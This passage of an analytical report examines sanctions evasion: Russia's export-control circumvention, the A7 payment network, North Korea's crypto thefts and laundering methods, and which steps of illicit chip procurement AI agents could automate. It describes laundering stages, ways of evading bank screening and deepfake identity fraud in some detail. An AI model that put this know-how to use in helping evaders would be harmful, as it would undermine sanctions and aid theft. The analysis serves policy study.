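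Using detailed customs data, Lefebvre (2026) similarly found in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* that new suppliers replaced much of the lost volume, but at significantly higher prices, especially for strategic goods. The controls blocked Russia's access to some integrated circuits but not to bearings, and they raised costs across a much wider range of goods.

### 2024: pressure on foreign banks

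In December 2023, the Biden administration issued Executive Order 14114, which allowed the Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Secondary sanctions punish a foreign company for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if the dealings have no connection to the United States. A bank under these sanctions can lose access to the dollar.

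The clearest sign that the threat worked comes from India. In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of goods from the tier that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales then grew so fast that India became Russia's second-largest supplier of them:

| Month in 2024 | Indian sales to Russia in this tier |
|---|---|
| June | $69 million |
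| August | $137 million |
| September | $7 million |

In July, the deputy US Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn its members about such payments. Sales peaked the next month, perhaps because banks let existing orders go through, and then fell by 95 per cent. Risinger and colleagues treat the fall as evidence that the threat was powerful, though they add that India and Russia were also trying to balance their trade. Direct sales from several European countries had also dried up abruptly in 2022, but those sellers had to obey their own governments' new controls, whereas India had imposed none. Sending the letter took few resources and did not require American officials to identify any front companies.

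The order had less visible effect on China. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump in the premium that Russia pays Chinese sellers. The premium rose over the longer term, but so did Russia's dependence on China, and it is hard to separate the order's effect on the premium from the effect of that dependence.

Central Asian banks also became more careful after American warnings, but that effect may have faded. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* cites a report that shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose again in 2025. Routes through South-East Asia shifted as well. Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar parts to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's sales of all priority goods reached a record $32 million in February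 2025. If Thai companies replaced Malaysian ones, the switch took about six months.

Trade statistics count goods by country, so they cannot show how quickly one Hong Kong distributor replaces another after a government blacklists the first. Payment networks leave a better record of such replacements because many of their transactions appear on public ledgers.

### From Garantex to A7

Garantex was a Russian cryptocurrency exchange popular with ransomware gangs and people under sanctions. *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes most of the official actions in the table below.

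| Date | What governments did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The US and Britain sanctioned Garantex | Kept it running for almost three years |
| March 2025 | American and European police seized its servers and froze over $26 million | Moved to a new exchange, Grinex, in less than two weeks |
| August 2025 | The US sanctioned Grinex, A7 and the issuer of the A7A5 token | Replaced tokens worth over $400 million and carried on |
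| October 2025 | The EU banned transactions in A7A5 | Continued through other exchanges |
| May to July 2026 | Britain and the EU sanctioned more exchanges, including HTX | HTX began generating new accounts rapidly |

Garantex kept operating under sanctions until a police operation closed it, and by then its operators had another exchange to move to. Blockchain analysts soon linked Garantex to Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) says the US Treasury identified Grinex as the successor, though Grinex denies any connection. The operators replaced Garantex in less than two weeks, but the United States took about five months to sanction the replacement.

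Much of the money moved as A7A5, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the value of an ordinary currency) pegged to the rouble. A Russian importer can change roubles into A7A5, swap that for a dollar stablecoin and pay a foreign supplier without going through a Western bank. Protos' *Has Garantex-linked Grinex dodged sanctions to move $6 billion?* relays a *Financial Times* finding that, after the August 2025 sanctions, someone destroyed almost 34 billion A7A5 tokens and replaced them with new ones, which hid their link to Grinex. A bank that checked the new tokens against a list of tainted ones would have found no match.

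The token belongs to a larger business, A7. Promsvyazbank, a state-owned bank that serves the defence industry, set up A7 in late 2024 with Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch. A7 pays foreign suppliers through "sub-agents", companies in third countries that use false trade documents to make the payments look like their own ordinary business (The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026)). A7 has hundreds of sub-agents, and no Russian customer appears in the payment chain, according to MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*.

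A7 claimed in January 2026 to be handling more than 2,000 transactions a day, with a total volume of about $91.5 billion, or 13 per cent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. At that rate over a full year, the average payment would be around $125,000, an ordinary sum for a trade invoice. The company has a motive to exaggerate. The US Treasury announced in *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026) that American investigators had traced $17 billion through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026. Investigators may have missed the rest, or it may have gone through other channels or never existed.

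Pressure on the exchanges appears to have hurt the rouble token A7A5 more than sanctions on the token itself. By late July 2026 trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96 per cent, according to 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026). The token is of little use to a supplier in Shenzhen unless an exchange will convert it into dollars. Few exchanges can do that in large amounts, so those that can are a chokepoint, at least for a while. Woodman (2026), in *Europe sanctioned crypto exchange HTX. Experts say the firm is deploying tactics*, reports that HTX responded to the pressure by creating accounts at a pace that can confuse compliance officers, although the company says compliance is its top priority.

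Payments may have continued after token trading fell, because A7's sub-agents can also use ordinary bank accounts, and the company has opened an office in Nigeria. In October the United States sanctioned the whole network and proposed a rule to bar fund transfers that involve its sub-agents. EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) reports that the officials joined that same month, so the Russian government evidently still considers A7 worth backing. PISM judges the results of crypto sanctions so far as "moderate" and expects AI to make the problem worse by automatically generating new addresses and layers of transfers.

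### What carries over to AI chips

Russia had the most trouble replacing goods that few companies make. This favours chip controls, because advanced AI chips have even fewer makers than the circuits on the priority list. Russia could also buy Chinese versions of most goods, since China has a vast manufacturing economy and is outside the coalition. China has no such outside supplier for advanced AI chips, so it has to make, smuggle or rent them.

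The Western parts that Ukrainian investigators keep finding in Russian missiles are weaker evidence against chip controls than they may seem. A missile needs a modest number of processors, many of them old and cheap, so even a small leak in the controls can sustain production. A developer training a leading AI model needs thousands of fast chips working together. Russia's stockpiles also stay useful longer, because an old processor guides a missile as well as it ever did, while an AI developer with old chips falls behind rivals with new ones. Old AI chips still have some use, though, as black-market prices for servers with the A100, which dates from 2020, tripled this summer.

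Other differences favour the smuggler. AI chips are so valuable for their size that a large quantity can cross a border in a few shipments. India's trade with Russia was easy to see in the statistics when it reached $137 million a month. At American prices, the same money buys about 340 servers with eight B300 chips each, which would probably fit in one large cargo plane. Sellers also have to hide the chips, whereas a Chinese company selling bearings to Russia could usually declare them truthfully. Customs records will therefore reveal less about chips than they did about Russia's imports.

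Pressure on banks should work less well against automated evasion than it did against Russia. Indian banks could see that they were handling payments from Russia, so a warning was enough to make them stop. In the invented order for Shenzhen, the reseller's bank saw only money from a Malaysian company. The Hong Kong bank that took the developer's payment had the best chance of noticing something, and a threat from the US Treasury might make such banks more careful. But A7 has shown that when banks start looking for the real customer, a network can respond by putting hundreds of plausible companies in between.

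Russia's price premium is a poor guide to the size of the premium on AI chips. Russia has paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war, while sellers in China were recently asking five to six times the American price for the newest Nvidia servers. The more general finding, that controls can keep costs high long after supplies resume, probably applies to both.

Russia's experience is no guide to rented computing power. Russian buyers relied on trucks, false labels and compliant customs unions because a missile factory needs the physical part, but a Chinese AI developer that rents chips abroad may never need any of these.

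## How North Korea steals and launders cryptocurrency under sanctions

North Korea, which UN sanctions cut off from most foreign trade and banking, steals cryptocurrency, whereas Russian companies mainly use it to pay for goods. Software moves the stolen money within minutes, and most of the transfers appear on blockchains, the public ledgers that record who sent what to which address. Investigators can therefore time the thieves' steps far more precisely than those of people smuggling chips or ball bearings, so the thefts are a good test of how much speed helps evaders.

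### From South Korean exchanges to Binance

North Korean hackers concentrated on South Korean crypto companies during the boom of 2017 and then turned to the rest of the world, according to the cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2023). The United States sanctioned their best-known group, Lazarus, in 2019. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, estimated that Lazarus had stolen $1.75 billion by 2020, according to The Block's *New report sheds light on how North Korean hackers used Binance* (2022). In March 2022 the hackers took about $600 million more from Ronin, a network built for a computer game.

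The largest theft of 2025 was from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, which lost about $1.5 billion in February. This was about three quarters of the $2.02 billion that Chainalysis attributes to North Korea for the year. Moving money out of Bybit's most secure wallets required several employees to approve the transfer. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* explains that the attackers tampered with the screen on which the employees checked what they were approving.

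TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, published the longest count. Its *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* covers 100 incidents since 2017, five of which account for $9.1 billion. The table compares its totals with those of Chainalysis. The TRM figure through 2025 is its overall total minus its total for 2026. The Chainalysis figure for 2024 is calculated from The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*, which puts the 2025 figure $681 million above the 2024 one.

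| Period | Amount stolen | Company counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| All years to the end of 2025 | At least $6.75 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2017 to 2025 | $5.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

The theft from Binance on 29 October accounts for $6.36 billion of the last figure. Without it, the 2026 total would have been about $1 billion, less than in either of the two previous years. Because a single theft can outweigh several years of others, the totals are a poor guide to whether North Korean hackers are steadily improving.

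Chainalysis's total to the end of 2025 is $1.35 billion higher than TRM's, probably mostly because the two firms disagree about who committed which theft. A blockchain records payments between addresses, but not who owns the addresses. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that analysts recognise North Korean hackers by habits, such as how they fund their wallets and make test payments, and sometimes by a wallet they have used before. But the professional launderers who work for North Korea also serve other criminals, so a familiar laundering route may identify the launderer rather than the thief.

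Price changes cause smaller differences between estimates. TRM valued the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance at $6.36 billion when it moved but $6.23 billion a day later, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) rounds to $6.4 billion. Percentages need even more care. Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025) puts North Korea's share of cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 at 59 per cent, while The Record's article puts it at 76 per cent. Both used Chainalysis's data, but the 59 per cent is a share of all thefts, including those from individuals, and the 76 per cent is a share of thefts from crypto companies.

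### Twenty minutes at Binance

The first investigation by Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, suggested that hackers had compromised a software engineer's laptop and used it to reach the systems that approve withdrawals (Matthews, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, 2026). Investigators later found other points of entry (The Korea Times, *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance*, 2026). The hackers could then empty Binance's "hot" wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw money quickly. Most customers' assets were safe in offline wallets.

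The thieves moved the money out across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, at more than $150 million a minute. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft. TRM had already reached the same conclusion with "high confidence", but North Korea denies it.

Some of the stolen tokens were dollar stablecoins. The company that issues a stablecoin can block any address from moving its tokens, then destroy the blocked tokens and issue new ones to the victim. White estimates that Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, froze about $2.4 billion. The operators of crypto networks froze roughly $600 million more, but some of them can only stop the tokens from moving, so neither the thief nor Binance may ever get that money.

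Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer. TRM's figures break down as follows:

| Where the money was on 30 October | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nearly $2.7 billion | 42 per cent |
| With the thieves, in assets that no issuer can freeze | $2.4 billion | 38 per cent |
| Remainder | About $1.26 billion | 20 per cent |

The remainder is too large to be a rounding error, and figures from Elliptic, a third tracing company, also leave one. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that Elliptic had counted $2.85 billion as frozen and $2.35 billion as still in wallets linked to the attack. Elliptic's total for the theft is $6.43 billion, so about $1.23 billion is in neither category.

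Falling prices explain about $130 million of TRM's remainder. Another $300 million might be frozen funds that TRM did not count, because Binance's tally of freezes was about $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) notes that this tally combined the work of several partners. More than $800 million is still unexplained. The thieves may have lost some of it in trading, since swapping large sums in a hurry gets poor prices. They may also have moved some through services where the tracing companies were no longer sure whose money it was. There are no firm figures for either explanation.

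Press reports differ on how much stolen cryptocurrency the authorities have recovered, mainly because they describe different legal steps. A freeze stops the tokens from moving. A seizure or restraint then puts them under a court's control, and forfeiture transfers ownership to the government, which can return them to the victim. The same money can go through every step, so adding the figures together can count it more than once.

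- By 30 October, issuers and network operators had frozen between $2.7 billion and $3 billion.
- On 12 November the Justice Department announced that it had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen money, as Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*.
- On 23 November the department began an action to forfeit over $1.1 billion. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts everything frozen, seized or returned by then at over $2.9 billion.
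- Binance had recovered only about $32 million by 21 November, according to 채 (2026), in *바이낸스 해킹 연계 지갑, 나흘간 이더 약 48만 개 이동…일부는 비트코인으로 교환*.

The last figure matters most to Binance, but sanctions exist to keep money from the North Korean government, and a freeze does that even if the victim waits years for repayment. By that measure, the freezes denied the thieves over two fifths of the haul. The thieves still kept $2.4 billion, more than North Korea's hackers stole in all of 2025.

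### How launderers turn tokens into spending money

Thieves can't simply spend stolen cryptocurrency, because tracing companies watch their addresses. Laundering breaks the visible link between the theft and the money. Launderers usually begin by swapping tokens that an issuer could freeze for ones that no issuer can freeze, and by moving the funds between blockchains so that investigators have to follow several ledgers at once. Within a month of the Bybit theft, they had converted 86 per cent of the stolen ether into bitcoin, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*.

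The laundering relies on software. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic had identified 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions within five days of the Binance theft. The Record cites a Chainalysis finding that North Korean hackers typically launder money in pieces of about $500,000, whereas other thieves move $1 million to $10 million at a time. At $500,000 each, $2.4 billion makes 4,800 pieces, and sending each piece through ten addresses would take 48,000 transfers, which would be easy for a script but hard for a team of people working by hand.

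The next step is mixing, which combines stolen money with other people's. In a coinjoin, a common method for bitcoin, ten users might each put in one bitcoin, and a single transaction then pays one bitcoin to each of ten new addresses. Anyone can see all twenty addresses, but not which new one belongs to which user. The method works less well when one user supplies a large share of the money. If the thief supplied six of the ten bitcoins, an investigator would know that each of the ten payments was more likely than not to be stolen money. A thief with hundreds of millions of dollars therefore needs many other users.

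The mixing after the Binance theft started slowly, then sped up. On 7 November, the thieves still hadn't moved their main holdings of ether, although they had turned about $175 million of other assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoins, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the mixing since 1 November took place in four days, while the launderers moved 488,000 ether out of their wallets. By 26 November, they had sent $342 million through coinjoins.

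In the last step, the cash-out, launderers convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money through brokers who trade privately, exchanges that don't check identities, and "money mules", who open accounts in their own names and pass the identity checks for someone else. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) warns that investigators must now trace the money into organised crime and cash. The networks also overlap with Russia's. ICIJ found that a Russian who launders cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at HTX, the exchange that Britain and the EU sanctioned in 2026.

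| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Malware steals passwords and gives remote access | Gain an employee's trust, often over weeks |
| Taking the money | Sends thousands of transfers in minutes | Plan the attack beforehand |
| Conversion | Swaps tokens and moves them between blockchains | Choose the routes |
| Mixing | Combines payments from many users | Run the service and attract its users |
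| Cash-out | Keeps accounts and splits payments | Hold bank accounts, trade privately, carry cash |

The stages that need people limit how fast laundering can go. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 brokers will each change $1 million of stolen cryptocurrency a day. They would need 120 days to cash out $2.4 billion, and faster software would not shorten that. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that a TRM executive said laundering the Binance money could take months or even years.

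Greig, however, quotes a researcher who says that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen cryptocurrency straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers pay in advance, the North Korean government gets its money early and they bear the delay, though they would presumably pay less for funds that are hard to move. North Korea may also avoid converting cryptocurrency to cash if a supplier is willing to accept stablecoins. White cites a 2025 report in which the international team monitoring the sanctions found that the country had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and copper.

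### One man's mixing service

Elliptic found that one person, using the pseudonym Kruw, coordinated most of the coinjoins in the Binance case. Software combines the payments, but someone has to run the server, and that person can refuse anyone's money. The launderers would lose the service that handled most of that $342 million if Kruw turned them away or police arrested him.

If Kruw were removed, North Korea's launderers would probably not lose the mixing service for long. Another operator could set up a server, and the operators of Garantex, the Russian exchange, needed less than two weeks to move to a successor. Attracting enough ordinary users would be harder, and a new service with few customers hides very little. Removing Kruw should delay the mixing of large sums and make it riskier, at least until those users move elsewhere.

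But blocking coinjoins would not stop the laundering, because the launderers have other routes. AsiaOne reports that more than $600 million of the stolen money passed through THORChain, an online exchange that swaps tokens between blockchains without checking identities, although some of it may have gone through more than once. TRM estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from these swaps. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the amount moved, far below the premiums Russia pays for electronics.

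### How the launderers responded to enforcement

Hackers took about $100 million from Harmony, another crypto network, in June 2022 and sent 41 per cent of it to a mixer called Tornado Cash within days. Fortune (2022) reported that the deposits were automated and resembled those after the Ronin theft. The United States sanctioned Tornado Cash that August, but lifted the sanctions in March 2025 after a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury. By then the launderers had many other methods. They used coinjoins and THORChain for the Binance money, and Elliptic also saw them create worthless tokens and trade them on exchanges that run entirely on software, so that no payment goes directly from a wallet with stolen money to the wallet that receives it.

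Large exchanges have become riskier for thieves because they hold their customers' money and can freeze it. Binance froze nearly $5.8 million linked to the Ronin theft, though this was only about 1 per cent of what the hackers took. Launderers have relied more on Chinese-language services with weak checks, such as the Cambodian platform Huione. The United States sanctioned Huione in 2025, but White still lists it among the usual channels a year later, along with a similar service, Tudou Danbao.

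Public warnings have had little visible effect on services that reject screening on principle. On 31 October the FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked crypto companies, specifically including THORChain's operators, to block them. According to its website, THORChain doesn't "censor" transactions, and the money kept flowing. One of its founders argues that criminals would go elsewhere if it shut down. The record since 2022 supports him, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

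Launderers have not found a way around a freeze by a stablecoin's issuer, so they try to convert stablecoins before the issuer acts. On 29 October they converted only some of their stablecoins in time. Swapping billions of dollars of tokens within minutes requires a counterparty for each trade, which may be why even hackers with fast software left so much in stablecoins.

### What is known about AI's part

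The best-documented use of AI is in a scheme that the FBI calls FaceStealer, which it disrupted in November 2026. Greig reports that North Korean hackers had used it to steal more than $400 million in 18 months. The hackers invite a target to a video meeting from the hijacked account of someone the target knows. In the meeting, the target sees recordings of several familiar people, all earlier victims. The hackers then claim that they can't hear the target and offer a link to a supposed fix, which installs malware. They also record the target's webcam during the meeting to use the footage against the target's contacts.

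Much of the deception depends on real recordings and stolen chat histories rather than AI, although in some cases the hackers used AI to create fake videos of well-known figures in the industry. The scheme grows because every victim supplies new faces and contacts. AI could improve it, for instance by letting a fake participant answer questions, but Greig's account doesn't describe the hackers doing that. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether FaceStealer was involved in the Binance theft.

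*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which security experts suggest that the hackers behind the Binance theft used AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Nobody has confirmed this, despite the article's headline. The experts infer it from how complex and precise recent attacks have been, which is weak evidence because North Korean hackers were already carrying out such attacks before AI models were any good. TRM's researchers suspected AI in an attack in April 2026, but that attack also needed people for weeks of manipulation and face-to-face meetings with the targets.

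The laundering is clearly automated, but that doesn't necessarily involve AI. A fixed script can split a payment into thousands of pieces, and the deposits after the 2022 Harmony theft looked like the work of one. Radar Digital reports that Elliptic found no evidence of AI agents making decisions in the Binance laundering. On present evidence, the thefts are at most AI-assisted evasion, which is better documented among North Korea's remote IT workers, who have used AI to hide where they live.

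### What speed can and cannot beat

In the Binance case, the Secret Service says that it and its partners identified and froze stolen funds within minutes. By the next day, between $2.7 billion and $3 billion had been frozen, and more than three weeks later the Justice Department put the total at a little over $2.9 billion. The figures cover slightly different things, but the tracing, warnings and court orders in between appear to have added very little. The thieves were too fast for anyone who had to review a transfer after it happened, but not for a company that could disable the asset wherever it went.

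Issuers can use that power only if someone alerts them. Binance knew which wallets the hackers had emptied and had every reason to tell Tether and Circle immediately. Chip smuggling has no such victim, because the front company pays the reseller in full. Payments through A7, the Russian network, look like ordinary trade to the banks that handle them. An issuer could freeze such a payment as easily as a stolen one, but only if it knew something was wrong.

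A stablecoin's issuer can freeze it, making it worthless to whoever holds it, but chips ordinarily have no issuer. Nvidia can't destroy a server in Shenzhen and give a replacement to the reseller it came from. Once the chips arrive, the buyer can use them for years.

Physical goods move more slowly than cryptocurrency, which puts the evader at a disadvantage. A crate spends days in warehouses, aircraft and customs halls, and a suspicious officer can stop it at any of them. Software can prepare the papers in seconds, but it cannot speed up the aircraft. Rented chips and model accounts are closer to stablecoins, because the provider keeps control and can cut a customer off mid-job if it finds out who the customer is.

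## Finding which steps of illicit buying AI can take over

The people who laundered the Binance money had fast software but still needed human help, and chip smugglers need even more of it because their goods are heavy and have to cross borders. The broker in the hypothetical Shenzhen order had eight jobs, from registering the front company to getting the servers running. AI agents could do some of these jobs far better than others.

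The table below draws mainly on two publications. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how North Korea and Iran use AI to evade sanctions. Arnold used to investigate sanctions breaches for the UN panel on North Korea. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) presents cases collected from members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. "No case" means that neither publication describes one.

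| Step | Documented use of AI | What current agents could do | What still needs a person or a physical act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming companies | No case of AI running the process | Complete and renew filings, build websites | A director whose identity satisfies the registry |
| Passing identity checks | Deepfakes and part-stolen identities have opened bank accounts | Answer a bank's follow-up questions | Someone to appear if the bank wants a live person or a visit |
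| Finding sellers | Fraudsters use AI to write emails and replies | Write to many sellers at once and handle the answers | A buyer whom a careful seller will trust |
| Producing paperwork | Forged identity documents, CVs and cover letters | Produce invoices, leases and contracts that agree with one another | Little, unless the seller contacts the supposed issuer |
| Paying | No case of agents paying for controlled goods | Pay from accounts that a user connects | An account holder who has passed a bank's checks |
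| Moving goods | No case | Book carriers and complete customs forms | Warehouse workers, drivers and aircraft |
| Passing inspections | No case | Answer written questions | Real servers at the declared address |
| Installing and servicing | No case | Configure software and diagnose faults remotely | Technicians, spare parts, power and cooling |

AI has gone furthest in faking documents and identities. FATF reports that criminals in one country merged victims' details with their own to create "hybrid" identities, which opened bank accounts and got past facial recognition. Those were fraud cases, but a front company must pass the same kind of check to open an account. Forged trade documents are a similar problem because, as Arnold points out, banks and traders can rarely inspect the goods and mostly presume that the papers are genuine. For example, the reseller in the Shenzhen order saw a lease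 but never saw a data centre.

Software helps much less with handling the crates. Arnold suggests that AI could one day choose the false customs description least likely to attract attention at a given port. But Malaysian officers stopped 30 servers in October, and a better description would not have helped once someone looked inside. The physical work does grow with the number of shipments rather than the number of front companies, so one warehouse crew could relabel crates for forty companies. However, the shared warehouse would then give investigators a way to connect those companies.

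### Agents that can already buy things

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month, having previously offered them only with a $100 plan. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on its own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots and Meta's rival product, Muse, can both use their owner's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). Each Dot also has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026), so it can keep working while its owner's laptop is off.

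OpenAI tests its agents on chores such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. The broker's agents would have a harder job than anything in that test, because server resellers ask who owns the customer and whether the customer's building has enough cooling. The software connections the agents would need do exist, though. Arnold notes that online business services already let other software form and register companies, and that banks increasingly offer similar access for payments.

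An agent can do a buyer's work but doesn't provide a separate identity to buy under. A Dot spends its owner's money from its owner's account, so forty Dots working for one broker would still look like one buyer unless he also had forty companies with bank accounts. Forty subscriptions cost $800 a month, about 0.2 per cent of the American price of a single server with eight B300 chips. A smuggler who handles million-dollar orders has little reason to care about saving on clerks, but he might greatly value being able to approach forty sellers in one afternoon.

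### Arnold's argument

Arnold expects evaders to move from AI-assisted to AI-enabled schemes over the next three to five years. His argument has four premises:

1. People limit how many shell companies a network can run, because someone has to file and maintain the paperwork for each one.
2. People make mistakes in the paperwork, and investigators use the mistakes to find the network.
3. A network often collapses when police arrest the people who hold it together.
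4. AI agents can do this work without the same limits on attention, without the same mistakes, and without anyone for the police to arrest.

He concludes that evasion could grow beyond what investigators can handle, and that arresting key people, as enforcement agencies have done for two decades, would stop working.

The limit on paperwork matters most to small networks. In *Beware the Robots*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Arnold cites Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping network with dozens of shell companies, and suggests that AI could create hundreds or thousands of such networks. A big enough organisation, such as Russia's A7 with its hundreds of sub-agents, can get part of the way to that scale by hiring. A lone broker in Hong Kong can't recruit that many people, so he has more to gain from automation.

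Mistakes have helped investigators. UN experts found several errors in the registration of a ship called the MT Koti, which led them to evasion networks they had not known about. AI would probably get rid of misspelt names and mismatched dates, but it might still make errors of its own. Arnold seems to agree, since he advises banks to look for contradictions that generative AI could overlook, such as a textile shipment that weighs as much as heavy machinery.

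Arnold's point about arrests is the weakest of the three, at least for networks that have a government's protection. He compares evasion networks with drug gangs, which might need months to replace a key person. The operators of Garantex replaced an entire exchange in less than two weeks, and no one has shown that they used AI agents. If evaders already recover that quickly, agents would help them less.

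The claim that agents would remove all three limits is a forecast. Arnold writes that agents "could potentially" manage parts of an evasion scheme, but he describes no case in which they have. He also expects that evaders will work faster with AI but still use secretive jurisdictions and intermediaries, who are usually people the police can arrest.

Arnold did his research between June and November 2025, with funding from the US State Department. He interviewed AI experts, talked informally to officials and others, and reviewed official reports and other literature. He cites documents rather than interviews in his footnotes, so a reader can't tell which conclusions came from the experts. He assumes in his predictions that people will use AI more and more, and so far they have. OpenAI launched Dots ten months after his research ended, and purchasing agents are now cheaper and more widely available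 than when he wrote.

Most of the AI uses that the paper documents involve forged documents, fake identities and deepfaked video calls. Agents that run networks of companies, adjust customs descriptions or keep operating after their owner's arrest are forecasts. Arnold blurs this difference in his summary, which lists as a finding that evaders "are beginning to use" AI to probe banks' screening systems for weaknesses. His chapter on the subject treats this as an emerging threat and describes what AI could do.

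### FATF's more cautious view

In a June report on complex sanctions evasion, FATF (2025) called the evidence on AI "too nascent to draw conclusions" and noted that there were few case studies. Arnold criticised this soon afterwards in his RUSI commentary as a lack of forward thinking that might hold back enforcement.

FATF has since moved some way towards his view. At its October 2025 meeting, FATF (2025) approved the paper on deepfakes and warned that criminals can exploit AI agents. The paper reports real cases from member countries of deepfakes defeating identity checks, but it lists laundering run by agents with minimal oversight among potential risks, which FATF labels "known-unknowns". In one scenario, which comes close to illicit procurement, a sanctions-evasion specialist has an AI system compare weak jurisdictions and rank routes for money and goods. FATF says that several of its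 scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify which. According to ANI's *FATF Warns Criminals Exploit Gaps in Virtual Asset Rules* (2026), FATF reported in July 2026 that criminals were increasingly using AI in cryptocurrency crime.

GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) goes further, stating that criminals now rent AI agents along with fraud kits and laundering services. It is the organisers' summary of a meeting of about 170 officials, bankers and researchers in Vilnius in October 2026. The attendees are well placed to know, but the executive summary names no example. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks*, an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight by Shaheen, Connor and colleagues (2026), has much weaker support. Its list of six ways in which AI may help sanctions evaders came from asking an AI, according to a note under the list.

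None of these publications describes a confirmed case of AI agents buying controlled goods. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful purchase by agents would look like any other order. Officials also find out late. According to Arnold, North Korea began using cryptocurrency in 2016, and enforcement took several years to catch up. Still, any estimate of how many chips agents have already smuggled would be a guess.

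### What North Korea's remote workers did with AI

The best-documented use of AI in sanctions evasion is North Korea's scheme to place its programmers in Western jobs under false identities. In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered countries to send North Korean labourers home by the end of 2019, and the pandemic then closed the country's borders. North Korea responded by having thousands of IT workers work remotely, mostly from China, Russia and South-East Asia. Arnold cites American guidance that one worker can bring in up to $300,000 a year. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports a UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year for the whole scheme.

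The first workers used forged papers and software that hid their location. As employers grew more suspicious, the workers turned to AI to write CVs and cover letters, invent online personas and change their faces during live video interviews. They also relied on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in America keeps the employers' laptops online so the workers appear to be there. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell that depended on both AI interviews and such a farm, which the security company Nisos had infiltrated. By September 2026 workers were also applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing (TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*).

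North Korea's network of IT workers has been recruiting more foreign accomplices, which suggests that AI cannot yet replace them. The network should have been among the first to make that switch, because it has thousands of programmers and any accomplice might talk to the police. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) warned that the workers had responded to better detection by paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, give fingerprints and even take urine tests. The workers had also set up more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, so that a single raid would do less damage.

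Some of the hiring is for work that AI agents ought to do well. The FBI reports that North Koreans pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to manually submit as many job applications as possible. It doesn't explain why they use people for this. Freelancers may simply be cheap, or job sites may be good at blocking automated applications.

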